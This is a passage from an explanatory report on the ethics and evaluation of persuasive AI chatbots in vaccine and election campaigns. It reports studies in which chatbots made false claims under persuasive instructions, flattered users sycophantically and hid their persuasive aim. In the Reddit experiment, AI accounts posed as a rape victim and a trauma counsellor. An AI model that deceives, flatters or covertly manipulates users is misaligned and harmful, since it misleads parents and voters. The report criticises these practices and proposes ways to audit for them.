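The researchers found no evidence that the versions of the AI that changed opinions most also produced the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. Across eight persuasion strategies in the second experiment, it was 0.18. With so few versions to compare, the experiments could have missed a moderate correlation. The result also doesn't show that an individual's opinions have no bearing on what they do. But a designer who picks the version that changes opinions most in a survey has no good reason to expect it to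 produce the most bookings or votes.

Opinions changed mostly among people who hadn't supported the petition, but most signatures came from people who already had. The Chinese vaccine trial fits this pattern, since most parents were willing from the start and more of them booked without becoming more willing. Chatbots may be better at getting people to act on views they already hold than on new ones, which would make them easier to justify.

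Signing a petition takes a minute or two, and the researchers say their results might not carry over to weightier choices such as vaccination. They also instructed the AI not to reveal that it was trying to persuade people. A chatbot that admits its purpose might have less effect, so an honest sponsor can't assume it would get the same results.

Sponsors should describe results by what the researchers measured. For example, a survey can support the claim that parents' stated intentions to vaccinate rose by 8 points, but sponsors need vaccination records to claim that the chatbot increases vaccination.

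### Measuring a chatbot that is meant only to inform

Evaluators of a voter guide shouldn't count changed votes as a success. Researchers at Stanford built a guide that drew its answers from Ballotpedia, a nonpartisan encyclopedia of elections, and tested it in 2024 with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas. The comparison group used whatever source of election information they preferred. According to Stanford's *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters*, people who used the guide reported a stronger intention to vote and less hostility towards the other party, and they chose candidates who more closely matched their own policy preferences.

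If that is right, the guide probably changed some votes, although nobody designed it to favour a candidate. A reviewer should therefore ask whether those voters moved towards their own priorities or towards one party.

*A nonpartisan source-grounded AI voter guide is perceived as trustworthy* (2026) reports that participants rated the guide as trustworthy and unbiased. However, a subtly biased guide could earn the same ratings. The researchers were also testing their own product, and they measured stated intention to vote rather than turnout.

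*BallotBot* (Ash, Galletta and Opocher, 2025) compared a chatbot based on California's official guide to the November 2024 ballot measures with an ordinary digital guide. The chatbot helped voters answer in-depth questions and made them less overconfident. It had no clear effect on whether or how they said they had voted. That result is close to ideal for an election office, though a campaign would consider it a failure.

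### What paid participants can't tell a sponsor

In most of these experiments, researchers paid participants for their attention. Outside a study, parents and voters can ignore the first message, leave after one reply or never open the link. Most people never answer a campaign text, and those who do may already be interested in politics. Even in the Chinese trial, where parents could use the chatbot whenever they liked, teachers helped recruit them and coordinators kept sending the link.

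This doesn't always make the experiments overestimate the effect. A worried mother who looks for a vaccine chatbot may listen more carefully than someone paid to take a survey. She may also come back several times, and nobody knows whether repeated conversations strengthen the effect or just become annoying. Vargiu and Nai point out that real voters also hear many competing messages, which could weaken an effect that looked robust in an experiment.

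Participants' beliefs about the chatbot also matter. According to Lin and colleagues' supplementary notes, they told American participants the AI was "neutral and non-judgemental". *Chatbots may influence voting intentions* (2025), a Nature Asia press release, says instead that participants knew it would try to persuade them. The researchers' own description of their procedure is the better evidence. If people were less wary because they thought the AI was neutral, a chatbot that says it works for a campaign could be less persuasive.

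All three vaccine trials used versions of GPT-4, which are much less capable than the best models of late 2026. Newer models may be better at persuading reluctant parents, but they would not shorten a six-month wait for the vaccine.

A health department can learn much about a chatbot's effect by running its own trial. It could randomly offer some parents the chatbot, send others a good leaflet with the same number of reminders, and check vaccination records six months later. It should also ask both groups how much they trust the department, since lost trust could reduce vaccination later.

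Public records in the United States show who voted but not for whom, because ballots are secret to protect voters from pressure. A campaign can therefore check whether its chatbot raised turnout, but it has to rely on what people say about their choice and can't be sure how many votes the chatbot won.

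## Choosing persuasive methods and keeping claims accurate

A trial can show which version of a chatbot changes the most minds, but that version may succeed through false claims or pressure that nobody would defend in public. Designers therefore have to choose the methods a chatbot uses as well as the results it aims for. The main methods are evidence and rebuttal, emotional appeal, social pressure, flattery, and tailoring to personal data. Each can be used in acceptable or unacceptable ways, and reviewers can often find the unacceptable uses in the transcripts.

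### Evidence and rebuttal

Giving people evidence and answering their objections is the easiest method to defend, because they can question and check what they read. It also works best, according to the largest test so far of what makes chatbots persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models argue with 76,977 UK adults about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared participants' final ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

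Each model received one of eight instructions at random. The basic instruction, simply to be as persuasive as possible, moved opinions by 8.3 points. An instruction to present lots of high-quality facts and evidence produced the largest shift, 10.6 points. Human campaigners often draw out the other person's views at length before arguing, or tie the issue to the listener's moral values, but instructions to use these techniques did worse than the basic one. Across the eight instructions, each extra checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

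The researchers also checked the chatbots' claims and found that two models were less accurate when told to argue from facts. A version of GPT-4o with web search rated 466,769 claims, and its ratings agreed well with those of two professional fact-checkers on a sample. Overall, it rated 81% of the claims as accurate. But when the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to argue from facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. With the same instruction, GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

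So asking the chatbot for high-quality facts led it to make more false claims. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Science News that a chatbot that needs a huge number of facts will "eventually" run out of good ones. The March 2025 GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation with that instruction and fewer than 10 otherwise. At those accuracy rates, a participant would have read at least nine false claims instead of about two.

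Falsehood itself doesn't seem to have made the claims persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The number of claims mattered, whether or not they were true. A sponsor that removes false claims without replacing them will probably lose some persuasive power, and it should accept that loss.

Even accurate evidence can become manipulative in large quantities. Twenty-five claims in nine minutes is nearly three a minute, too fast for anyone to check. If people take the quantity as a sign that the case must be strong, the chatbot is exploiting a mental shortcut. The experiments can't distinguish these people from those who weighed the evidence. Reviewers of transcripts should count the claims in each reply and check some from late in the conversation, when the model may have used up its strongest evidence. They should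 also check whether the chatbot answers objections or just responds with more facts.

### Why better training didn't fix the problem

Among models that the researchers had given the same conversational training, bigger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. Across all the models, a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with 1.6 points more persuasion. But training done after a model has learned from its main body of text often mattered more than size, and it didn't reliably improve accuracy.

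| Change | Effect on persuasion, in points | Effect on share of accurate claims, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Second model picks the most persuasive reply (open models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Training on earlier persuasive conversations (open models) | +0.3, no clear effect | +4.9 |

For the method in the middle row, the researchers trained a second model to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the largest predicted effect. This raised a small, freely available Llama model from about 6 points to about 9, about the same as the older GPT-4o. A campaign could therefore build a very persuasive chatbot without much money, and without the safeguards that large developers put on their own models.

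Hackenburg and colleagues also selected the 500 conversations they expected to be most persuasive, given the model, training, instructions and use of personal data. These moved opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. They averaged 22.1 claims, 29.7% of them inaccurate, or between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation. Conversations overall averaged 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate, or about one per conversation.

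A vendor can spread falsehoods without anyone deciding to lie. If it tests dozens of chatbot instructions and keeps whichever change opinions most, it will tend to keep those that produce inaccurate claims. A better procedure is to set a minimum level of accuracy and compare the persuasiveness of only the versions that meet it.

More persuasive chatbots aren't always less accurate. Training on earlier persuasive conversations made models more accurate and no less persuasive, and the clinician who checked 50 replies from Sehgal and colleagues' HPV chatbot found no errors. If Rand is right that chatbots make false claims when they run out of accurate facts, they should make fewer about a vaccine with decades of research behind it than about an obscure transport policy.

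Models have also improved since 2025. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) reports that the share of answers with factual errors on ordinary voter questions fell from 8.2% to zero for ChatGPT between autumn 2025 and early 2026, and from 6.9% to zero for Google's AI search summaries. But those systems had no instructions to persuade. In Lin and colleagues' election experiments, chatbots told to persuade voters made some false claims despite instructions to stay factual, and made more of them when arguing for right-leaning candidates, as Vargiu and Nai point out. A sponsor therefore has to test its chatbot's accuracy with its own persuasive instructions in place.

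### Emotional appeals

Feelings are often part of understanding a risk. A parent who reads that measles can cause brain inflammation and feels nothing probably hasn't grasped the danger. Brown accepts that an emotional appeal can make people's beliefs more accurate by drawing attention to reasons they would otherwise neglect. But she worries that the same message reaches very different people, so it is hard to evoke the right amount of feeling in everyone.

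She imagines an anti-smoking campaign that asks smokers to picture their families watching them struggle to breathe. It also shows photographs of diseased lungs and lists what the health service's money could buy instead, such as better school meals. The campaign may frighten readers without teaching them how likely these harms are, and some may think that quitting will pay for school meals.

A chatbot can adjust its tone to each person, which partly addresses Brown's worry, but it can also keep trying different approaches until it finds one that hurts them.

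*CHIBE tested ChatGPT on measles vaccine questions* (Ross, 2026) describes a good example of a borderline appeal. Staff at CHIBE, a behavioural economics centre at the University of Pennsylvania, asked ChatGPT for help convincing a sceptical relative. One of ChatGPT's suggestions was a "regret test", in which the relative imagines vaccinating the child, who gets a sore arm, and then imagines refusing and the child becoming seriously ill with measles.

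Thinking about regret is reasonable, but this version compares a mild result of vaccinating with a terrible result of refusing. A fair comparison would include a child who has a fever-related seizure after the vaccine, a rare effect that ChatGPT mentioned elsewhere, and an unvaccinated child who is never exposed to the virus. It would also include the likelihood of each outcome. The argument would lose little force, because vaccination would still come out well ahead, particularly in Pennsylvania, which had recorded more than 1,000 measles cases by early October 2026.

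An emotional appeal becomes manipulation when it produces fear or guilt that the facts don't support and the user can't easily see that happening. A reviewer can check for three warning signs: frightening scenarios described without saying how likely they are, appeals that get stronger after the user refuses, and appeals that use something the user confided, such as a death in the family.

### Social pressure and the Michigan letters

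Telling a parent the county's true vaccination rate gives her useful evidence. A famous voting experiment tested much stronger forms of social pressure.

Before a Michigan primary in August 2006, the political scientists Alan Gerber, Donald Green and Christopher Larimer sent each of about 80,000 households one of four letters. They published the results in 2008.

| Letter | Turnout |
|---|---|
| None | 29.7% |
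| Reminder that voting is a civic duty | 31.5% |
| Notice that researchers would check whether the household voted | 32.2% |
| The household's own voting record | 34.5% |
| The household's record and its neighbours' | 37.8% |

The last letter listed who on the street had voted in recent elections and promised an updated chart afterwards. It raised turnout by 8.1 percentage points, a very large effect for a letter. This kind of letter also makes people furious. In 2016, Ted Cruz's presidential campaign sent Iowans a similar mailer headed "Voting violation", with grades for them and their neighbours. Iowa's secretary of state, a fellow Republican, condemned it.

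The Michigan letter is a hard case because it did so much right. It aimed to raise turnout, favoured no party and used public records, and its purpose was too obvious for it to be manipulation. But it threatened to expose people who didn't vote. Jacobs says persuasion must not significantly burden any option, and being shamed in front of the neighbours is a burden. Making a voting record available on request from an election office is also quite different from mailing it to every household on the street. The letter showing only the household's own record had more than half the effect without involving the neighbours.

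A campaign chatbot with access to the voter file could do the same thing in conversation, by telling a man that he skipped the last two elections and his neighbours didn't. A health department that did this with vaccinations would also reveal private medical information. Reviewers should allow a chatbot to tell people what others do, if the figure is true, but not to suggest that others will find out what the user does. They can search transcripts for the user's own voting or vaccination record, names of people the user knows, and promises to check up later.

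### Flattery

A mother who feels judged may stop listening, so it is fine for a chatbot to thank her for a question or tell her that many parents share her worry. Warmth becomes manipulation when the approval depends on her choice. For example, saying "You're obviously a mother who does her research" just before a booking link suggests that such a mother would book. This is worse than openly trying to shame her, because she may not notice the effect.

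Chatbots can also flatter users by agreeing with them. In February 2025, researchers asked each of five popular chatbots 50 questions on health topics prone to misinformation, including vaccines. eWeek's *Grok Had Highest Share of ‘Highly Problematic’ Health Answers* reports that 49.6% of the answers were problematic, and that some hedged in ways that created a false balance between scientific and non-scientific information. According to Newsday, the researchers partly blamed the chatbots' tendency to tell people what they seem to want to hear. Newer models do better, so the figure is out of date, but half-agreeing with a doubtful parent is still tempting because it keeps her in the conversation.

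A reviewer can check for conditional praise by running the same conversation twice and changing only the ending, so that the mother books an appointment in one version and declines in the other. The chatbot should be equally polite in both. The reviewer should be more suspicious of compliments about the person than of compliments about the question.

### Tailoring to personal data

Tailoring saves people time. A parent who is worried about side effects doesn't want to read about the price first, and a voter who rents may have no interest in property tax. Hackenburg and colleagues found that using personal data added very little persuasion, although many people fear that chatbots will use it to find the perfect argument for each voter.

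The researchers tried three ways of using personal data. Some models received the participant's starting opinion and the reasons for it. In later experiments, the researchers also used nine other details, such as age, education, ideology and party. They trained some models on conversations that included this information, and they used it to help a second model choose the most persuasive reply. On average, personal data added 0.43 points, and no method added more than one point, whereas the instruction to use facts added 2.3.

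This doesn't prove that data is useless to a persuader. A chatbot without a profile still adapts to whatever the user types, so the researchers were comparing more tailoring with less. They also didn't test the kind of detailed file that a data broker might sell. But the result makes it hard to justify collecting such files. A campaign without them avoids the privacy risk and gives up perhaps half a point out of 100.

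Tailoring becomes manipulation when it uses data that reveals a weakness rather than an interest. A chatbot can start with school funding because a voter has children, but it shouldn't bring up crime because his purchase history suggests that he is afraid of burglars. Reviewers often can't see this manipulation in a single transcript, because each message looks reasonable by itself, but they can find it by asking the chatbot the same questions under several invented profiles. The order and examples in the answers can differ, but an anxious mother and a calm one should get the same risk figures.

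### True statements that mislead

All of these methods can mislead people even when every sentence is true. Suppose that 20 in every 10,000 children are hospitalized with an illness, and a vaccine cuts that to 10 but causes a serious reaction in one child in 10,000. A chatbot might write that the vaccine reduces hospital admissions by 50%, while serious reactions affect only 0.01% of children. Both figures are correct, but the benefit is a relative change and the harm is a share of all children, a practice that Brown calls "mismatched reporting". On the same scale, the vaccine prevents ten admissions for each serious reaction. That is a strong case for the vaccine, but a reader who compares 50 with 0.01 may think the ratio is 5,000 to one.

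Brown lists other omissions that are common in health messages. A message may leave out the size of the benefit because a small number wouldn't motivate anybody. It may promote screening by giving the total number of cancer deaths, without saying how many of those deaths screening would prevent. It may also leave out scientists' uncertainty.

Chatbots can omit candidates by accident. States United found no factual errors in ChatGPT's answers in early 2026, but 88.9% of its answers about who was running for governor left out at least one declared candidate. Arizona alone had at least nine declared candidates. A voter given four real names will reasonably assume they are the only choices, and may never hear of the candidate she would have preferred.

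A campaign can do something similar on purpose. Its chatbot might truthfully tell a voter that the opponent "voted against the school meals bill" but leave out that she voted for a more generous one the same afternoon. A campaign may keep quiet about its own candidate's weak points because voters expect that, but this omission gives the voter a false belief about the opponent.

Checking each sentence against a source won't catch any of this. A reviewer should write down what an ordinary reader would conclude from the reply, then check that conclusion as if the chatbot had stated it.

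### Does saving lives justify hidden persuasion?

Brown uses relevance theory, an account of communication by Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson, to explain why such omissions wrong people. People constantly leave things unsaid and rely on others to fill them in. If someone asks whether you are going for a picnic and you answer that it's pouring, they know that you aren't. This works only because listeners assume that speakers mention what is relevant.

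A message that looks like balanced health information but lists only benefits implies that there are no drawbacks worth knowing. A writer who knows of such a drawback is using the reader's cooperation against them. Brown calls this "sneaky" persuasion and compares it to defecting from a joint effort. Everyone gains from being able to take information at face value, and communication would become impossible if enough people abused that trust.

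An obvious and serious reply is that vaccines save lives, and that following the norms of communication does not help a child who dies. Brown allows for exceptions where other people face large harms.

But the reply works only if concealment saves lives that the same vaccine and chatbot wouldn't save without it, so the covert message should be compared with the best open one. In the two Western vaccine trials that tested an official text, the text did about as well as the chatbots, and offering facts worked best in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. None of these studies compared open messages with covert ones, so concealment might still help, but a health department can't assume that it does.

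The department also has to consider what happens if parents find out. Suppose that hiding a side effect gets 100 more children vaccinated this year, but that discovery would lead to 500 fewer vaccinations later. Hiding it then does more harm than good if the chance of discovery is above one in five. Brown admits that her prediction of lost trust is rather speculative, and nobody knows the real numbers. But with a chatbot the chance of discovery is high, because thousands of people can ask about that side effect and post screenshots of the answers.

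The reply supports only a narrow exception for an emergency in which the department has good evidence that an open message would fail. Ordinary childhood vaccination doesn't meet that condition.

### Choosing the sources

A designer can prevent many false claims by choosing the chatbot's sources, as Hou and colleagues did in China. Two tests in autumn 2026 show how much that choice affects accuracy.

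ChatGPT did well on the basic facts in CHIBE's informal test. Ross writes that it strongly recommended the measles vaccine, described two doses as 97% effective, and answered that the best available evidence shows no link with autism. When asked what to tell a doctor to support refusing the vaccine, it suggested bringing the child's medical history and offered to help with questions.

ChatGPT did worse when the testers asked for key papers on the vaccine's health risks. It promised to separate papers that documented real adverse effects from ones that later research had contradicted or journals had retracted, and then listed none. This looks more like a failure, although Ross counts it among the times ChatGPT resisted pressure to support refusal. Researchers have studied the vaccine's rare side effects, and a parent who asks for that research and doesn't get it has a reason to suspect that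 someone is hiding it.

The US government launched its own chatbot, America.gov, on 29 September 2026. Its developers had help from Google's Gemini and SpaceXAI's Grok, according to Legum's *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies* (2026). In *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions* (2026), Gounder notes that it promises "simple answers only from official government sources". Its health sources include agencies run by Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines. Gounder, a physician, asked it 37 questions and got a mix of right and wrong answers. *Whopper of the Week* (2026), by the advocacy group Defend Public Health, cites a harsher judgement from Paul Offit, a paediatrician and vaccine expert, that the chatbot gives false and biased information about vaccines.

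Restricting a chatbot to official sources is normally sensible, but it doesn't guarantee accurate claims. Fortune (2025) reported that in November 2025 Kennedy personally had the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention change its vaccine safety page. The new text described the claim that vaccines don't cause autism as unsupported by evidence, although many large studies have found no link. CBS News explained that the old heading, "Vaccines do not cause autism", stayed above the new text with an asterisk because of an agreement with Senator Bill Cassidy. A chatbot drawing on that page could have given either answer and cited its source correctly.

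Official sources are the best choice for facts that officials decide. The office that publishes a voter registration deadline also administers it, so a voter guide should use that office's website. States United found that ChatGPT mentioned a state election site in only 39.4% of its answers and relied heavily on Wikipedia for information about candidates. But no agency decides whether a vaccine causes autism, so for questions like that a designer should use several bodies that don't answer to the same politician, such as medical societies, other countries' health agencies and independent reviews of the research. If they disagree, the chatbot should tell the parent and explain which has the better evidence.

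A chatbot may stop giving an accurate answer even when its sources are sound. When asked about fraud in the 2020 election on its first day, the America.gov chatbot said that official assessments had found none large enough to change the outcome. A day later, it replied to the same question that it didn't comment on past elections, according to The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026). It still corrected Donald Trump's claim about record inflation under Joe Biden. In *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*, Lotz (2026) found that some users got answers about that election while others got refusals. Legum calls the change censorship, but it is unclear whether the administration altered the settings.

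Whatever the cause, an official finding about fraud isn't political commentary, and voters could no longer get it from a chatbot their government had told them to use. A reviewer who reads only the answers the chatbot gives would miss this. Addressing it requires asking the chatbot the same list of questions every day and making the sponsor explain publicly why an answer changed.

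## Disclosure and consent

Even if a chatbot makes only accurate claims, it can wrong people who don't know what it is or what it is for. A user may need to know five separate things, so a label that says "AI" may not be enough disclosure.

| What the user learns | What it protects | When it should come |
|---|---|---|
| This is a machine | The trust and sympathy people reserve for other people | No later than the machine's first message |
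| It is trying to persuade | The ability to discount one-sided advice | Before its first argument |
| Who pays for it | The ability to judge the sponsor's interests, and to complain | In the first message |
| Which methods it uses | The ability to notice a tactic and resist it | Whenever it draws on personal data, and otherwise on request |
| What happens to the data | Privacy | Before the user types anything personal |

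Someone who mistakes a chatbot for a volunteer may keep replying out of politeness, or believe a story it tells about its own children. Campaigns can easily fail to disclose the AI, because it usually joins only after a person has sent the opening text. If that text doesn't mention the AI, the AI's first reply must disclose it.

People can know that a chatbot is a machine without knowing its aim, and a parent may well assume that a machine is neutral. Even if they know the aim, they may not know who is paying for it. A chatbot that argues against a soda tax could belong to a residents' group or to a drinks company, and voters would weigh its arguments differently depending on which.

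Persuasive methods are harder to explain briefly. In *Towards Ethical Argumentative Persuasive Chatbots*, Al Anaissy, Vesic and Nevejans propose showing users a diagram of the whole argument at the end of the conversation. It would include each point's source and counterarguments, and the persuasive methods the chatbot used. This would help people check what they had read, but a parent may have already booked a vaccination appointment by then, so the diagram should be available throughout the conversation.

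Disclosure about data has to come early because people can't take back what they have typed. Javaid reports that campaigns use the information their bots collect about voters to shape later messages. A man who mentions his wife's cancer while asking about hospital funding should already know that the campaign will keep what he wrote.

### Labels that say "AI"

Early evidence suggested that a chatbot persuades better if people think it's human. In *Effects of Persuasive Dialogues* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), a chatbot asked 790 people to give some of their $2 payment to Save the Children. Some participants saw the name "Jessie" and the others saw "Jessie (bot)". People who thought Jessie was human were more likely to donate. Personal questions such as "Do you have kids?" also worked better on them, and didn't help with people who thought Jessie was a bot.

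The "(bot)" label hardly affected what people believed. About 36% of those who saw it still thought they were talking to a person, compared with 34% of those who saw only "Jessie". Beliefs therefore weren't randomly assigned, and people who enjoyed the conversation may have been both more likely to think Jessie was human and more likely to donate. Among participants who believed the name on the screen, the odds of donating were about 40% lower with the "(bot)" label. That comparison leaves out everyone who doubted the name, so the two groups may differ in ways other than the label.

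*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes an experiment with vaccine messages written by GPT-3. People liked the messages less when a label credited an AI than when it credited a human authority such as the CDC. However, people can dislike a message and still find it convincing.

More recent experiments have mostly found that AI labels make little difference to persuasion. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans a message about a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that an expert AI had written it, some that a human expert had, and the rest nothing. The messages moved opinions by 9.7 points out of 100 on average, and the labels had no significant effect, although nearly everyone who was told that an AI had written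 the message believed it. Older people reacted more negatively to the AI label than to the human one. Dolan (2025), in *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, similarly found that talking with an AI weakened conspiracy beliefs whether people thought it was a machine or a person.

Some labels fail because people don't read them. In a German experiment with a short text about nutrition, only about 42% of people who read the version with an AI label remembered that it had named any source (Hedrih, 2026, *Marking an informational text as AI-generated does not influence its ratings*).

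### What changes when people learn the aim

A sponsor loses more persuasive power by revealing what the chatbot is trying to do than by revealing only that it is an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested this in July 2026 with 1,500 UK adults. All of them talked with the same chatbot, which argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. One group saw no disclosure. Another saw a prominent AI label before the chat and a banner throughout it. A third saw the label plus the chatbot's actual instructions, which were to argue for the policy using facts and evidence, without revealing that it was trying to persuade.

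| Disclosure | Average change in opinion, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 |
| AI label | 13.1 |
| AI label, aim and instructions | 6.3 |

The AI label probably had no effect because it gave people no new information. At least 98% in every group knew they had talked with an AI chatbot, and 29.5% of those who saw no label falsely remembered one. Inattention can't explain the result, since nearly everyone who saw the label remembered it.

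The instructions made people argue back more in their own minds, rate the conversation as more manipulative, find the campaign's methods less acceptable and favour stronger penalties for the campaign. Still, a chatbot that admitted its aim moved opinions by more than six points, so persuasion can work without secrecy.

An honest sponsor might lose less than half its effect. Participants in the third group learned both that the campaign was trying to persuade them and that it had told the chatbot to hide this. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr couldn't separate the effects of these two disclosures, and participants might naturally have resented the concealment more. A sponsor that never gave such an instruction would have no concealment to disclose. On the other hand, participants had to exchange at least two rounds of messages, whereas real voters could leave as soon as they learned the aim.

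In a shopping experiment, a chatbot was less persuasive when told to hide its persuasion. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book to keep from a selection in which a random fifth of the titles were sponsored. When they told the chatbot to push the sponsored titles, 61.2% of people chose one. When they also warned people and labelled the titles "Sponsored", 55.5% did, a drop that could be due to chance. When they instead told the chatbot to push the titles without being noticed, 40.7% did. Choosing a free book matters far less than vaccinating a child, but the result is a reason to test an open version before assuming that it will fail.

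Disclosing a bad method doesn't make it acceptable. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot that always took their side. A banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong made people trust it slightly less. But the banner didn't reliably make them less sure they were in the right, or more willing to repair the relationship. A designer whose chatbot flatters users should therefore remove the flattery rather than add a warning.

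### Could a vaccine chatbot claim the exception?

The 1999 guidelines excuse designers from any disclosure that would significantly undermine an ethical goal. Preventing cancer is plainly an ethical goal, and halving a chatbot's effect would significantly undermine it. One estimate from the Chinese trial is that the chatbot led to one extra vaccination for every 31 parents offered it. At that rate, a health department that offered a chatbot to 10,000 parents would get about 320 extra vaccinations. If telling parents the chatbot's purpose halved that number, about 160 fewer children would be vaccinated.

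The loss of influence from disclosure is a real drawback, and some of it would come from parents rejecting good evidence simply because they dislike being persuaded. But parents who know the chatbot's aim can also ask what it is leaving out, which is the purpose of disclosure. If any loss of influence justified an exception, sponsors could avoid disclosure precisely when it mattered most.

Disclosure probably wouldn't halve the department's effect. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite earlier research suggesting that disclosure changes little when people can already tell that someone is trying to persuade them. Most parents would expect a health department to favour vaccination, and the department wouldn't need to tell its chatbot to hide this. It could also use the official leaflet, which is open about its aim and persuades about as well.

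The exception is hardest to justify for hiding that the chatbot is a machine, because recent experiments suggest that disclosing this reduces its influence almost not at all. The department must also disclose who is paying, since parents need to know whom to question if the advice is wrong. It should disclose the chatbot's aim even if this makes the chatbot somewhat less persuasive, because parents who don't know the aim can't agree to be persuaded.

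The exception can apply only to the disclosure of methods. A chatbot doesn't need to interrupt a story about a cancer patient to explain why stories are persuasive. It's enough if the department publishes the chatbot's instructions and the chatbot answers honestly when a parent asks why it told the story. The chatbot may leave a method unmentioned to save time or keep the conversation readable, but not if parents would object on finding out.

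Researchers can sometimes withhold more, because participants have agreed to take part in a study. Hackenburg and colleagues, for example, could hide whether a persuader was human or AI because every participant had given informed consent. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) describes a riskier study whose consent form warned that some information might be inaccurate. The researchers didn't hide that participants were talking to an AI, and they corrected the false claims before participants left.

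### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on ChangeMyView, the Reddit debate forum. The forum's users had not agreed to take part in a study and did not know that the accounts were AI.

According to *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026), language models wrote 16 possible replies to each post, another model picked the most promising one, and the system posted it after a random delay. In one version, the researchers first had a model infer the person's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their posting history. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the instructions for this step falsely said users had "provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data".

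In April 2025, the forum's moderators revealed that the accounts had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. Jaidka and Ahmed analysed the 1,532 comments the moderators released and found that 43% adopted an identity in the first person. Although language models have no personal experience, about 65% of the comments appealed to it.

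The researchers defended the study in a note to the moderators, quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). They said that people on the forum ask for arguments against their views, that disclosing that the comments were AI-generated would have made the study impossible, and that they had checked every comment for harm. They admitted breaking the forum's ban on AI comments but thought the subject important enough to justify it. Their preliminary results suggested that the AI was three to six times as successful as people at changing minds.

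Part of this defence is reasonable. Experiments with paid volunteers can't fully show how AI persuades people in ordinary arguments, and someone with worse motives could run the same accounts without admitting it. The university also initially told the moderators that the project yielded important insights and that the risks were minimal.

Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the study "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether people on the forum would still trust that they were talking to one another. According to Search Engine Journal, the moderators also objected that the researchers had switched from the values-based arguments the ethics committee had reviewed to personalised ones without consulting it again. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the study morally and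 legally wrong, and the company banned the accounts.

In *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (Horizons, 2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst explains when an ethics committee might let researchers proceed without participants' consent. The risk should be no greater than in daily life, no other method should be able to answer the question, and the knowledge should be worth the intrusion. Researchers should tell participants about the study as soon as possible afterwards and let them withdraw their data. They also need permission from whoever looks after the community, as they would from a school's administration.

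The Zurich study fails at least two of these conditions. Hurst thinks the use of a trauma therapist persona probably took the study out of the low-risk category, though she admits she might not have foreseen this as a reviewer. The researchers also didn't contact the moderators until the experiment had ended. The moderators wrote that they would have refused permission, which makes the failure to ask them worse.

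The study also probably didn't need all of its deception. The researchers may have had to hide the AI to see how people would respond naturally, but they could have hidden it without inventing a rape victim. The defence that users wanted counterarguments overlooks the forum's ban on undisclosed AI. Users had agreed to argue with strangers under that rule, so they had not agreed to argue with a hidden AI.

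It is less clear who was responsible. The ethics committee had called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to inform participants as much as possible and follow Reddit's rules, but its advice wasn't binding. The university later said the lead researcher had left before the experiment began, according to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*. The researchers eventually apologised and decided not to publish.

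A health department that posted in a parents' forum as invented mothers would have an even weaker defence, because it wouldn't be producing research others could learn from. Labelling the accounts as AI wouldn't make them acceptable either, because the claim "I nearly lost my son to measles" would still be false even if readers knew a machine had written it. Jaidka and Ahmed similarly argue that disclosure rules aren't enough and that auditors should examine how AI systems make themselves seem credible.

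### Opening a chatbot and receiving a text

A parent who opens a vaccine chatbot can read who runs it before typing anything, and she can close it, but she has agreed only to what the page describes. If the page offers answers to questions about the HPV vaccine, she hasn't agreed to let the chatbot try to change her mind. The page should state that aim next to the button that starts the chat. Parents should also be able to book an appointment without using the chat, so that they don't have to accept persuasion to get one.

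Someone who gets a campaign text didn't choose the conversation. The campaign found their number and started it, so it has more to explain and less space to do it. Stefanie Party, of Cleveland, told Javaid that she gets up to five political texts a day and often can't tell who sent them. If she replied "who is this?", she would be asking for information she needs before she can consent, so the AI shouldn't treat her reply as permission to persuade her.

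A short text can cover the essentials: "I'm an AI assistant for Ana Ruiz's state senate campaign, and we'd like your vote. The campaign keeps your replies. Any questions? Text STOP to opt out." That is 152 characters, within the 160 allowed in a standard text message. If an outside group were paying, the text would have to name that group instead.

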